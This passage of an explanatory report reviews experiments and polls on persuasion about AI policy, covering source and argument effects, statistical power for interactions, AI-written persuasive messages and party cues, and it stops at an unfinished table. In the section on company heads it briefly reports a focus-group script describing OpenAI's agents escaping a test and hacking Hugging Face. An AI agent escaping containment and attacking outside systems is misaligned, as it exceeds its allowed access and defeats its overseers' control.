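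The pattern fits the elaboration likelihood model well, but the evidence is weaker than its fame suggests. The study had about 18 students per message, and the interaction between relevance and source only just reached statistical significance. The sample was also too small to show that the students with nothing at stake had ignored the arguments. Their 0.3 could be noise or a real effect about a quarter as large as the other group's. Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann found the same two-way pattern in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, using a magazine advertisement in which either sports celebrities or ordinary citizens endorsed a product.

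Only two of the eight experimental groups differed significantly from the group that heard no message, and both had heard strong arguments for an examination that might affect them. For the students with nothing at stake, the commission's advantage of 0.7 seems to combine a gain of about 0.5 over hearing no message when the source was the commission with a loss of about 0.2 when it was a school class. Both figures are uncertain because the no-message group had only 18 people and the experimenters added it about two years after the main study, at the request of the journal's reviewers.

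Kruglanski and Thompson's objection about length and order also applies here. Students could learn about the source from a line of background but had to follow a whole recording to judge the arguments.

### A worked example

Suppose 2,000 adults rate a conditional ban on superintelligence from 0 (strongly oppose) to 100 (strongly support). Before they answer, the experimenter randomly assigns each person one of four messages to read, with 500 people per message. The figures below are invented.

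| | No expert | Expert | Effect of the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak argument | 50 | 56 | +6 |
| Strong argument | 58 | 60 | +2 |
| Effect of the stronger argument | +8 | +4 | |

The table contains three quantities that a researcher might want to estimate (statisticians call them estimands). The average effect of the source is the mean of 6 and 2, which is 4 points. The average effect of the argument is the mean of 8 and 4, which is 6 points. The interaction is the expert's effect with a strong argument minus the expert's effect with a weak one:

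(60 − 58) − (56 − 50) = 2 − 6 = −4

Subtracting along the other side of the table gives the same answer, 4 − 8 = −4. The minus sign means that the expert and the strong argument together add less than the sum of their separate effects. The expert alone adds 6 points and the strong argument alone adds 8, a total of 14, but people who got both are only 10 points above people who got neither.

A different sample of 2,000 people would produce somewhat different means. The standard error measures how far an estimate typically strays from the true value for this reason. Gelman (2018), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, derives it for both kinds of effect. Let N be the total number of people and σ the standard deviation of their ratings, here 25. An average effect compares one half of the sample with the other:

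√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N = 50/44.7 ≈ 1.1

The interaction combines four means, and each rests on only a quarter of the sample:

√(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N = 100/44.7 ≈ 2.2

By the usual rule, an estimate is statistically significant if it is at least about two standard errors from zero. The source effect of 4 and the argument effect of 6 are well above this threshold. The interaction of −4 is not significant, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −8.4 to 0.4. The data are compatible with no interaction, but also with an interaction of −8, which would mean that the expert adds 8 points when the argument is weak and nothing when it is strong.

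To show an interaction, a researcher has to test the difference between the two effects. Here that difference is −4 points with a standard error of 2.2, which isn't significant at the 5% level. The expert's effect is clearly significant among readers of the weak argument (6 points) and insignificant among readers of the strong one (2 points), but this doesn't show that experts matter only when the argument is weak, because two such effects can easily differ by chance. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, lists this mistaken inference among the reasons why so many underpowered studies appear to find interactions.

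This experiment also can't establish whether the argument or the source mattered more, the comparison that interests campaigners most. The argument's average effect is 6 points and the source's is 4. The 2-point gap equals the difference between two cells of the table (58 for a strong argument without an expert, 56 for a weak argument with one), and its standard error is about 1.6.

A larger sample would narrow the uncertainty, but the result would still depend on how weak the experimenter made the weak argument and how eminent the expert was. A weaker argument would have increased the argument's effect, and replacing "no expert" with a convicted fraudster would have increased the source's. The 2-point advantage of arguments over sources therefore applies to those particular messages. To learn about a real campaign, a researcher has to test sources and arguments that the campaign might choose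 between, preferably several of each.

Published tables can also leave unclear which effect the researcher estimated, and readers often mistake the effect in one group for the average effect. If the analyst codes "no expert" and "weak argument" as 0 and the alternatives as 1, the regression coefficient for the expert is 6, the effect for readers of the weak argument. If the codes are −0.5 and 0.5, the coefficient is 4, the average effect across both arguments.

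Detecting an interaction usually takes many more people than detecting an average effect. In each row below, the expert's average effect is 4 points, and an experimenter would need about 1,225 people for an 80% chance of detecting it.

| Expert's effect with weak and with strong argument | Interaction | People needed to detect the interaction |
|---|---|---|
| 8 and 0 | −8 | 1,225 |
| 6 and 2 | −4 | 4,900 |
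| 5 and 3 | −2 | 19,600 |

The last row is the case in Gelman's title, where an interaction half the size of the average effect needs sixteen times the sample. He treats that case as a reasonable default, and his 2023 follow-up works through the other two. A study with just enough people to have an 80% chance of detecting an average effect has about a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half as large. When such a study does detect one, the estimate is on average more than three times too large. Surprising interactions in small persuasion experiments therefore deserve suspicion, even when they are statistically significant.

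### Why an interaction does not reveal the route

Even if a bigger study confirms the −4, the result would have more than one possible explanation. People who saw the expert's name may have stopped attending to the argument (the peripheral route), which would explain why the stronger argument gained them only 4 points instead of 8. But people who read everything carefully could produce the same four means. A strong argument might mostly convince them by itself, so an expert's agreement would add less to it than to a weak argument. Or the name might have led them to interpret a vague argument generously.

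A positive interaction would be no easier to interpret. It would appear if people reasoned correctly about a source's reliability, as in Hahn and colleagues' network, but also if the source made them pay closer attention. The four means measure what people concluded, not how much they thought.

Researchers therefore have to measure or change how much people think about the argument. If people rely on the expert because they aren't reading closely, the expert should persuade them less and the argument more once they are made to read closely. Little should change if they were already reading closely.

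The classic way to change how carefully people think about a message is to change its personal relevance. For a ban on superintelligence, the experimenter might tell some readers that a bill would take effect in their own country next year, and others that it would take effect in a distant country in ten years. But relevance can also bias people. A student who may have to sit an exam has a reason to dislike it as well as a reason to think about it, and a programmer whose job depends on AI is in a similar position. Experiments on whether this kind of relevance makes people process messages without bias have given "somewhat unstable results", according to a Purdue dissertation, *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion*.

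Distraction has the opposite effect because it makes it harder to think. Macmillan's *Elaboration Likelihood Model*, a textbook chapter, describes a 1976 experiment in which students heard either strong or weak arguments for halving their tuition fees while noting where an X appeared on a screen. When the X appeared every 15 seconds, only the strong arguments persuaded them. When it appeared every 5 seconds, they favoured the cut whichever arguments they heard. An online researcher could distract people by asking them to remember a long number while reading, although some would presumably write it down.

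Researchers can also measure how much people usually enjoy thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, instead of changing how much they think. They ask people how far they agree with statements about enjoying mental effort. People high in need for cognition should distinguish more sharply between strong and weak arguments. Comparing people by this trait gives weaker evidence than changing how much they think, because researchers can't assign the trait at random, and people who enjoy thinking may also differ in education or many other ways.

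Replications have also given the prediction only weak support. The original 1983 study, like the experiment in Missouri, used strong and weak arguments for comprehensive examinations. A large collaboration, Many Labs 3, repeated it with 2,365 participants. According to FORRT's *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*, participants again found the strong arguments more compelling, but the interaction with need for cognition was not reliably different from zero. The psychologists Luttrell, Petty and Xu suspected that the procedure was at fault, and they found the interaction after revising it. Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues (2017), in *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat*, then ran the revised procedure at nine sites with 1,219 people. The interaction appeared again but was much smaller, at about 2.5% of the variation that the rest of their model left unexplained.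 They couldn't confirm that the revised procedure worked better than the one that had failed. The effect is probably real, but small enough that the early studies must have exaggerated it.

Thought listing comes closest to observing elaboration directly. After reading the message, people write down their thoughts, and judges who don't know which message each person read sort them into favourable, unfavourable and irrelevant. If the expert's name works as a simple cue, it should raise support without producing many thoughts about the reasons. If it affects how people interpret the reasons, more of the thoughts should be favourable. However, people may invent justifications afterwards, and asking for thoughts can prompt some they wouldn't otherwise have had.

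The Missouri experimenters asked students to recall the arguments rather than list their thoughts. Students for whom the examination was relevant recalled no more than the others, and recall had almost no correlation with agreement. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman took this to mean that evaluating an argument matters more than memorising it. That is plausible, but they only inferred from the students' attitudes that relevance made them think more.

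### Elaboration through dialogue with a language model

A conversation should make people think more than a leaflet does, because they have to answer. Human persuaders vary in charm and wording, but a language model can hold thousands of conversations in much the same style. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) used language models to test whether elaboration, or thinking a message through, increases persuasion. Their two experiments on American adults in May 2024 covered immigration (1,862 people) and controversial topics in schools (1,819 people), not AI policy.

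Participants answered three policy questions, and GPT-4 then argued against their position, or for one side if they had none. One group read a generic message. A second read a message tailored to their demographics and views. A third had a six-turn conversation in which the model argued directly. A fourth had a six-turn "motivational interview", a technique borrowed from therapy, in which the model asked questions meant to help people persuade themselves, and introduced no new arguments. Two control groups read or chatted about board games. Everyone then answered the policy questions again.

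Attitudes moved about 2.5 to 4 percentage points towards the model's side compared with the control groups, except after the motivational interview about immigration, which had no clear effect. The generic message, the tailored message and the direct conversation did about equally well, and the motivational interview was often the weakest. Argyle and colleagues had predicted that the interview would do most and the generic message least. The experiments were large enough to detect differences of about 1.5 to 2 points between the approaches, so any advantage of conversation over a single message must have been small.

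These results count against the popular idea that people change their minds more when they engage more deeply. The elaboration likelihood model instead predicts that more thought makes strong arguments more persuasive, weak ones less persuasive and cues less influential. Testing that would have required strong and weak arguments, or credible and doubtful sources, in both the leaflets and the conversations. Argyle and colleagues varied neither argument strength nor source credibility, and checked that the core arguments were similar across the conditions. Since everyone heard a case against their own view, the extra thought may have produced objections as well as agreement. The study also didn't test the model's other main prediction, that attitudes formed by careful thought last longer, because people answered the final questions in the same session.

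The conversations may not have increased elaboration much, either. Six turns with a chatbot can be a chore, and some people will type the minimum. The language model also had the participant's background in both types of conversation, so the researchers didn't test dialogue without tailoring. The fairest test of dialogue is therefore to compare the direct conversation with the tailored message, and the researchers found no clear difference there either.

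Argyle and colleagues say their results may mean the theories need to be revised or replaced, but they urge caution because longer conversations, repeated contact or a human partner might have different effects. Petrova (2026) reported the same caveats under a stronger headline, *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion*.

Participants in the motivational interview talked a lot but received no new reasons, and their views changed least. This hints that people respond to the arguments themselves. But the interview also differed in tone and purpose, so it can't replace an experiment that removes only the reasons.

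### What can go wrong

If a survey describes a ban as proposed by Bernie Sanders, readers may assume it would be stricter than the same ban proposed by a Republican. Their answers then reflect the policy they imagine as well as the source. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) studied this problem in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, mainly with vignettes about foreign policy. When a survey calls a country "a democracy", respondents also change their beliefs about where it is. Random assignment doesn't prevent this, because respondents sensibly fill in missing details from how the world usually is. Dafoe and colleagues also reviewed scenario-based experiments and found signs that researchers were aware of the problem in only 14% of them.

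Dafoe and colleagues recommend placebo tests, which are questions about background facts that should be the same for everyone. In an experiment on superintelligence, the researcher could ask how long the ban would last and whether it would affect existing chatbots. If readers of the two versions answer differently, the source's name has changed the policy they have in mind. Asking people to consider the scenario in the abstract didn't help in their tests. Spelling out details helped, but only with those details and closely related ones. A third remedy is to say that the presenter was chosen by chance. The text might say, for instance, that two signatories drew lots. Readers then have less reason to infer anything about the proposal from who presents it, although the story becomes rather odd.

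A psychologist who wants to know whether people defer to expertise has to separate deference from the other inferences readers draw from a name like Hinton's. A campaign that only wants to know whether his name on a leaflet raises support can count all of those inferences, because voters will draw the same ones.

People can also infer who is speaking from the argument itself. Even with no name attached, a text about human extinction may sound as if an AI safety campaigner wrote it, and one about beating China as if a hawkish senator did. In the Missouri experiment, students rated how qualified the author was on a scale from 1 to 11. They gave the commission 6.8 and the school class 5.7, a difference of 1.1. Students who heard strong arguments gave the author 7.6, and those who heard weak ones gave 4.9, a difference of 2.7. The strength of the arguments thus affected the ratings more than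 the author's credentials did. Some of the measured effect of the arguments may therefore have arisen because strong arguments made students think better of the source.

That rating was a manipulation check, a question that shows whether participants perceived what the experimenter varied. Many people skim surveys and miss a name in the opening line, or see it and don't believe it. If half the readers notice the laureate and his name moves those readers by 8 points, the experiment will show an average effect of 4. The 4 is useful for predicting what a similar message would achieve, and the 8 for understanding how people respond to experts. Dropping everyone who fails the check could make the remaining groups no longer comparable, because people may remember a famous singer more easily than an obscure laureate.

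Far fewer people notice a message outside a survey. Barabas and Jerit's *Are Survey Experiments Externally Valid?* (2010) compared three national survey experiments on Medicare and immigration with two real government announcements on the same subjects. Information changed attitudes in the surveys, but the announcements had a detectable effect only among people who were exposed to them. Because everyone in such an experiment is shown the message, the measured effect can greatly overstate what the same message would do to a whole country.

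Argument strength should be tested before the experiment, but many researchers rely on their own judgement instead. If the "strong" and "weak" arguments both turn out to be mediocre, the experimenter will find little effect of arguments and may wrongly credit the source. A weak argument can also be so weak that it counts against the proposal. Macmillan's example from the tuition experiment is that halving fees would lead to larger classes, which most students would see as a reason not to halve them. Pretests define strength by how favourably people respond when they think about an argument, so strong arguments are already known to persuade people who think. The experiment adds information by measuring how much that advantage shrinks when people think less.

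Participants may also guess what the researcher hopes to find and answer accordingly. Mummolo and Peterson tested this in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* by repeating five political science designs with more than 12,000 participants and telling a random subset what the experimenters intended. The information didn't alter the treatment effects. This is reassuring for ordinary online surveys, but students in a laboratory may be more eager to please because the researcher is nearby.

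Some studies have no comparison group and only ask people about a policy before and after they see a message. Suppose support for a ban rises by 5 points. The message might have caused the rise, but the first set of questions could also have caused it by getting people to think about the subject. If days passed between the two surveys, so could a news report. If support also rises by 3 points in a comparison group that reads about board games instead, the message accounts for only 2 of the 5 points.

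If an experiment has a control group, asking each person twice makes the estimates more precise. People who favour a ban beforehand mostly favour it afterwards, so measuring each person's change removes much of the variation between people. If the two answers in the worked example had a correlation of 0.8, the standard deviation of the change would be about 16 instead of 25, and the standard error of the interaction would fall from 2.2 to 1.4. The same 2,000 people would then be enough to distinguish the interaction of −4 from zero. But some people may repeat their first answer to seem consistent, which would hide part of the effect.

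## Experts, scientists and famous signatories as sources

In a factorial experiment, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025, *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*) varied both what Americans read about AI's effect on the environment and who supplied the information. They then asked whether AI companies should face stricter environmental rules, but did not ask about a pause or a ban.

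### A scientist or a news article

Brodeur and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and analysed answers from 2,142 of them. Four groups of about 430 people each read a different short text, and a control group of 426 read nothing.

The positive text claimed that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by 40% if governments also adopted efficiency policies and cleaner electricity. The negative text claimed that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity in a year as Ireland does, and that AI's total consumption could grow to be comparable to that of the Netherlands or Sweden. Half the readers of each text saw the figures attributed to a scientist or a scientific study, and half saw them attributed to a news article. The two versions of each text differed only in this attribution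 and a link to the source.

Everyone then rated how likely they were to support stricter environmental regulation of AI companies, from −100 (very unlikely) to 100 (very likely). The control group averaged 42. The negative text raised support by 5.4 points and the positive text lowered it by 4.2. Neither change is significant in the usual two-sided test (p = 0.053 and 0.14). Brodeur and colleagues had registered their predictions in advance, so they used one-sided tests, in which the negative text's effect is significant (p = 0.027) and the positive text's is not (p = 0.069). The 9.7-point gap between the two texts' effects is much stronger evidence that content mattered (p < 0.001).

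The table shows how far each version moved support for regulation compared with the control group.

| Text | From a scientist | From a news article | Scientist minus news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | +7.6 | +3.3 | +4.3 |
| Positive | −2.5 | −6.0 | +3.5 |
| Negative minus positive | 10.1 | 9.3 | |

Averaged over the two texts, readers moved only about 0.4 points further in the text's direction when the source was a scientist. Support for regulation was about 4 points higher with a scientist as the source (last column), but greater persuasiveness should not produce this pattern. If readers trusted the scientist more, the positive text should have lowered their support more when it came from a scientist, and it lowered it less.

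Brodeur and colleagues conclude that the messenger had minimal impact. One sentence in their discussion says the messenger generally made a difference, but it contradicts their abstract and estimates and is probably missing a "not". For support for regulation, their data justify a weaker conclusion. The estimate that the scientist added 0.4 points to a text's effect has a standard error of about 2.3, so the scientist could plausibly have added nearly 5 points or taken 4 away. The texts moved people by only about 5 points on average. The researchers planned for enough participants to detect a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation between any two groups, which is about 10 points on this question.

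The evidence is much better for beliefs about the environment. On a similar scale, the positive text made people about 21 points more optimistic about AI's environmental impact, and the negative text made them 29 points more pessimistic. Switching between the scientist and the news article changed these figures by about 2 points at most, so the messenger's share of the effect here must have been small. The results also show that beliefs and policy views are only loosely connected, since a 50-point difference in beliefs came with a difference of less than 10 points in support for regulation.

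Of the study's 14 outcomes, the messenger made a significant difference only to how much people wanted a fridge with AI in it. With two texts for each outcome, chance alone would produce about one significant result.

### Why two respectable sources can look alike

Brodeur and colleagues had no group that read the facts without a source, so they could not detect an effect shared by all the sources they tested. Suppose the Irish electricity figure raises support for regulation by 2 points with no source named, and by 6 points when it comes from either a scientist or a newspaper. Each source then adds 4 points, but comparing the two would show no difference. The study also had no group that read the facts from a source most people distrust, so it can't show what would happen if the same text came from an AI company or an anonymous social media account.

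Their participants did trust scientists more than the news media. Before reading anything, the control group rated their trust in information from scientists at 74 out of 100 and from the news media at 47. This gap may have mattered less than its size suggests, because the news version was full of projections and figures in terawatt-hours that readers could easily have guessed a journalist had got from a researcher. Brodeur and colleagues describe this version as news media reporting on scientists' findings. If readers saw it the same way, both groups were ultimately relying on a scientist. Some readers may also have missed the attribution.

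The scientist in the text was also anonymous and recommended nothing. Readers got facts from him and drew their own conclusions about regulation. The signatories of the 2025 statement, by contrast, endorse a policy, and most people who read their names cannot check the judgement behind it. A reader who can follow a link to an electricity estimate needs to trust the source less than a reader wondering whether anyone could control a superintelligence.

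An average near zero may also hide opposite reactions, if a scientist's name persuades people who trust scientists and irritates people who don't. In a survey of 2,519 American adults in October 2025, the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that opinion on AI was not polarised by party, but that Republicans and Democrats differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. Brodeur and colleagues measured participants' trust in scientists and in the news media beforehand and registered a plan to compare people with high and low trust, but they left that analysis for future work.

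They cite an earlier experiment by Hafner, Elmes and Read on how households choose their heating, which compared four messengers who differed in knowledge and trustworthiness. The messenger made no difference there either, but the framing of the message had a substantial effect. Both studies dealt with energy, where readers can weigh costs and savings without much help, so neither is a good guide to a dispute about whether experts' fears of extinction are sound.

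### The signatories of the pause letter

On 3 April 2023, days after an open letter called for a six-month pause, YouGov (2023) told 20,810 American adults that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter, citing fears of "profound risks to society and humanity". When asked about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, 69% supported it and 13% opposed it.

Critics suspected that the question had pushed people towards saying yes, so YouGov ran an experiment between 7 and 11 April. It randomly assigned 1,000 adult citizens to one of three wordings. One asked only about the pause, one repeated the original question, and one added that critics thought the letter overstated the risks and threatened research that had enormous economic and social benefits.

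| Survey and wording | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April: leaders and their fears | 69% | 13% |
| 7–11 April: the pause alone | 57% | 22% |
| 7–11 April: leaders and their fears | 61% | 19% |
| 7–11 April: leaders, their fears, and critics | 60% | 20% |

(Some later accounts give 58% for the bare question, including a list of AI polls by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI.)

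YouGov concluded that wording seemed to have little effect. The 4-point gain from mentioning the leaders is small, but with about 333 people per wording, its standard error is nearly 4 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from a 3-point loss to an 11-point gain. YouGov would have needed about 2,400 people per wording to have an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point difference.

Even a sample of that size could not have shown whether the signatories or their reasons persuaded people, because YouGov added both a source (more than 1,000 technology leaders) and a reason (profound risks) between the first wording and the second. If mentioning the leaders lowered support for the pause by 2 points, because people resent the technology industry, and mentioning profound risks raised it by 6, the net gain would be the same 4 points. Separating the two effects would take two more wordings, one with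 only the leaders and one with only the risks. The third wording has the same problem, because it introduces some critics and their argument together. Adding them lowered support by 1 point, which is well within sampling error.

Two groups in the table answered an identical question, yet support was 69% on 3 April and 61% about a week later. That difference is bigger than any among the three wordings and probably too big to be chance. The first survey took place while the letter was fresh in the news. The second covered only citizens and asked about the pause after a series of questions on human extinction. Any of these differences might have contributed to the fall. If YouGov had also changed the wording, many readers would have attributed the 8-point drop to that.

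Rethink Priorities, a think tank that studies public attitudes, deliberately toned down YouGov's question. Its version mentioned only "some" technology leaders in favour of a pause and added the opposing view of "other technology leaders". *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023) estimated from the responses that 51% of American adults would support a pause and 25% would oppose one, while 20% were neutral and 4% didn't know.

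YouGov's third group read that more than 1,000 leaders supported the pause and unnamed critics opposed it, so the better-known source still favoured the pause. The Rethink Priorities version gave the two sides equal standing, and support was 9 points lower. Elsey and Moss suggest that their neutral framing may explain the lower figure, which is a more cautious reading than attributing the difference to the eminence of the pause's supporters.

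The 9-point gap is not an estimate of the wording's effect, however, because people were not randomly assigned to one poll or the other. Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,444 people from Prolific and used a statistical model to adjust the results to the national population, while YouGov drew on its own panel. The polls also ran on different days and placed different questions before the one on the pause. Only Rethink Priorities offered a neutral answer, but this probably explains little of the gap. Among people who took a side, support was 75% in YouGov's balanced version and 67% in the Rethink Priorities poll.

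Another question in the same report shows that two polls can get very different results with similar wording. Monmouth University asked in January 2023 whether a federal agency should regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and 55% were in favour. Elsey and Moss asked almost the same question in April and estimated 70% support. Opinion may have shifted between the polls, but the samples also differed, and the two results alone can't show which explains the gap.

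### The same message from a different author

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, isolated the effect of the source more cleanly, because they changed only the stated author of each message. The messages covered research into geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate), imports of medicines, salaries for college athletes, and the legal liability of social media platforms, but none of these four policies concerned AI regulation.

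OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote one message in favour of each policy, and the researchers corrected any factual errors. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans each rated their support for one policy from 0 to 100, read the message about it, and rated their support again. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told others nothing about the author.

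Support rose by 9.74 points on average. It rose about 1 point less when people thought the author was an AI than when they thought it was a human expert, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 points less to 0.8 points more. The AI label and no label gave almost the same result, which implies that calling the author a human policy expert added only about 1 point compared with no label.

This null result is stronger than the one about scientists and journalists. Most participants believed the label they were given about the author (95% for the AI label and 89% for the human one), so inattention can't explain the result. The confidence intervals are narrow, and the researchers chose policies on which few people have firm views, which should have made it easier for a source to sway them. When the researchers excluded participants who had not believed the label, the human expert's advantage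 grew to 1.8 points and came close to significance. That comparison is less reliable because it excluded 74 people from the human group and only 29 from the AI group. Older participants reacted worse to the AI label, by about 3 points.

The 9.74-point figure is less certain, because the experiment had no comparison group that saw no message. But any effect of answering the same question twice should have been equal in all three groups, so Gallegos and colleagues can still say that the stated author mattered little.

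Two features of the experiment limit what it implies about famous scientists. Both labels presented the author as an expert, so comparing them only contrasts one kind of expert with another, although the group that saw no label partly makes up for this. The researchers also had GPT-4o use expert endorsement as one of its persuasive techniques. Even readers of an unlabeled message on geoengineering could therefore find experts endorsing the policy in the text, so an expert label may have added little. The author's identity might have mattered more in a message without such endorsements.

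Gallegos and colleagues published their study in the journal *PNAS Nexus* in 2026, while Brodeur and colleagues released theirs as a discussion paper. Together, the two studies suggest that a line of attribution adds little to a message that already contains good evidence. Campaigners more often have room for a name and hardly any evidence. Making expertise itself the argument doesn't always help, because "most experts are worried" has performed poorly against other reasons for concern about AI.

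### Company heads and self-interest

When the head of an AI company warns that AI is dangerous, listeners have to decide why he would say so. Some might reason that a businessman wouldn't frighten his customers and regulators without cause. Others might suspect that he is advertising how powerful his product is, or hoping for rules that his smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. Suppose both listeners start out 20% confident that the danger is real, and both think that he would warn with probability 0.5 if it were. The first thinks that he would warn with probability 0.1 if there were no danger, and the second puts this at 0.4. After the same warning, the first should be 56% confident of the danger:

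(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.10 / 0.18 ≈ 0.56

The second should be only 24% confident. They agree about his expertise but disagree entirely about his motives. By the same reasoning, a former employee would be more convincing if she gave up valuable shares to speak, and less convincing if she had a book to sell.

Opponents of regulation encourage suspicion of its supporters' motives. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), political groups backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures close to President Trump accuse safety campaigners of promoting rules that would favour Anthropic, an AI company whose early investors included major donors to the AI safety movement. Anthropic has replied that effective governance requires more scrutiny of every AI company, including itself. The accusers also have commercial interests, so a consistent sceptic would discount them too.

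The best available evidence on how the public responds to warnings from company heads comes from Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), a summary of focus groups held in July and August 2026. Engagious played messages about AI risk to separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who turned a dial to show their reaction as they listened. The first version of the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as the reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

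For the second round, Engagious removed the three executives and described how OpenAI's agents had escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the change had a sizeable persuasive effect and that the risks no longer seemed far-fetched to people.

A real event may persuade people better than a famous executive does, but these two rounds can't establish that, because the second had different sessions and a script that had changed in other ways. For example, the new script included an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising. Engagious did not assign people to the versions at random. It also removed a source and added a piece of evidence in the same step, so even a randomised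 comparison of the two scripts could not have separated the effects of those changes. To learn whether conservatives distrusted the executives or doubted the danger, Engagious would have needed to give the same warning without the names.

The first script's failure also concerned beliefs rather than policy. Participants in that round supported all six safety measures that Engagious described, such as government testing of AI systems and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. A source who fails to convince people that AI might kill them may therefore not reduce support for ordinary regulation. That failure is more likely to reduce support for a ban on superintelligence, because fear of a catastrophe is a large part of the case for a ban.

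### Famous names and the 2025 statement

Searches of the research literature and the wider web found no experiment that tested the effect of the signatories of the *Statement on Superintelligence*, and none that randomly assigned members of the public to be told that a particular AI researcher, company head, former employee, cleric or celebrity supported a ban on superintelligence. Unpublished campaign research may well exist, but for now any claim about how Geoffrey Hinton's signature affects public support is a guess.

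*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) includes an experiment that comes close, in some respects, to testing whether the source persuades the public. Each participant read a randomly assigned passage by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy, the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a WIRED journalist whose article did not mention existential risk. But the participants were AI experts, who differ from the public in what they know and whom they admire. The passages also differed in content. Russell's summarised fears about controlling AI, while Aschenbrenner's told a vivid story about the near future, so a difference between their readers could reflect either the author or the text.

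People's stated trust is only a rough guide to which signatories might help. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, people trusted international bodies, university and non-profit researchers, and independent technology journalists for guidance on AI safety. One in five trusted nobody. Asked who should determine how advanced AI develops, people put international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations ahead of technology companies. This suggests that Yoshua Bengio, a university professor, would be a better signatory than an executive, though people who say they trust professors may not recognise his name. In Brodeur and colleagues' study, participants said they trusted scientists far more than the news media, but their answers hardly depended on which of the two they had read.

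There is even less evidence on fame. In the advertising experiment by Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann, sports celebrities helped to sell a product mainly to people who had little reason to care about it. The result may not carry over to policy, since a consumer product is very different from a ban on superintelligence. If it does, Prince Harry's signature would have the most effect on people who hardly think about superintelligence, and according to Petty and Cacioppo's theory, their support would fade soonest. A celebrity may also help by getting the statement into newspapers that would otherwise have ignored it, an effect this kind of experiment can't detect.

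Other signatories may persuade only particular audiences. Transformer singled out Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader who was an early supporter and adviser of Donald Trump. His name might sway conservative Christians and no one else, in which case the average effect in a national sample would be close to zero. The effect of his religion would also be hard to separate from that of his politics, because his name is also a party cue for some readers.

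A direct test would be fairly easy to design. Participants would rate the conditional ban, read a text and rate the ban again. One group would read the statement without any names, others would read it with the names of a few AI scientists, a few celebrities or a few religious leaders, and a further group would read about something else. Short descriptions, such as "winner of the Turing Award", would help people who don't recognise a name, but the test would then also measure the effect of the description. If ratings varied about as much as in the earlier worked example, researchers would need about 1,000 people per version for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference between two lists. They would need about 4,000 per version if the true difference were only 1 point, like the one Gallegos and colleagues found for a human expert.

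## Party leaders as sources

Party leaders have an advantage over scientists as sources because voters already know whether they trust them. An American who has never heard of Yoshua Bengio probably has an opinion of Donald Trump. But many people may like a policy less once they learn which party supports it.

### How a party cue works

Party cues should matter most on new issues, before voters know which side their party is on. Suppose Congress is debating whether to override state AI laws, and a voter with no view on the matter hears that her party's leader is in favour. She can adopt his position without learning what any of the state laws require. She would learn nothing from a similar announcement on abortion or gun control, because she has known his position for years. A ban on superintelligence is probably still a new issue for most people.

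Researchers disagree about why voters follow these cues. One explanation is group loyalty. A voter thinks of herself as a Republican, and backing the party's position is part of being one. The other explanation is that she reasonably infers the policy's merits from the party's support. If the party has usually shared her views on business and taxes, its endorsement is evidence that the policy serves people like her, much as an expert's warning is evidence of danger. A voter who reasons this way should change her mind when she learns that the policy would hurt her, while a loyal one might not.

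Trump had publicly taken both liberal and conservative positions on several issues, which gave researchers an unusual chance to compare the two explanations. In *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), the political scientists Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope could truthfully tell some people that he backed a liberal policy and others that he backed a conservative one. None of the policies concerned AI. Many Republicans followed him in either direction, although those who use a party cue to learn which policy is conservative should hesitate when he endorses a plainly liberal one. Following him was most common among strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump, people who knew little about politics and people who called themselves conservative.

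Barber and Pope conclude that group loyalty motivates these voters more than ideological principle does. Their experiment shows a strong party cue, but voters may still have been inferring a policy's merits from Trump's position. People who know little about politics have the most reason to rely on a leader, and people who approve of Trump may trust his judgement even when he departs from conservative doctrine. The self-described conservatives' behaviour is harder to explain this way, unless by "conservative" they mean little more than "Republican".

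### Why cues are stronger on some issues

Party cues can also make very little difference. In *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues*, Guisinger and Saunders report nine foreign policy experiments, none about AI, from a 2012 survey of 2,000 Americans. Everyone read a short description of each issue. A control group read nothing more, while three other groups also read the same passage giving an expert view, attributed to experts with no stated party, to Democratic experts or to Republican experts. The experts were described as economists, security specialists or members of Congress, depending on the issue, so the experiments tested party labels and not named leaders.

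Two of the issues show the contrast. The experts opposed retaliating against China for allegedly manipulating its currency. They favoured adopting "cap and trade", a system that limits greenhouse gas emissions and lets companies trade permits to emit. The table shows how many percentage points each version added to agreement with the experts, compared with the control group.

| Experts' stated party | China's currency: Democrats | China's currency: Republicans | Cap and trade: Democrats | Cap and trade: Republicans |
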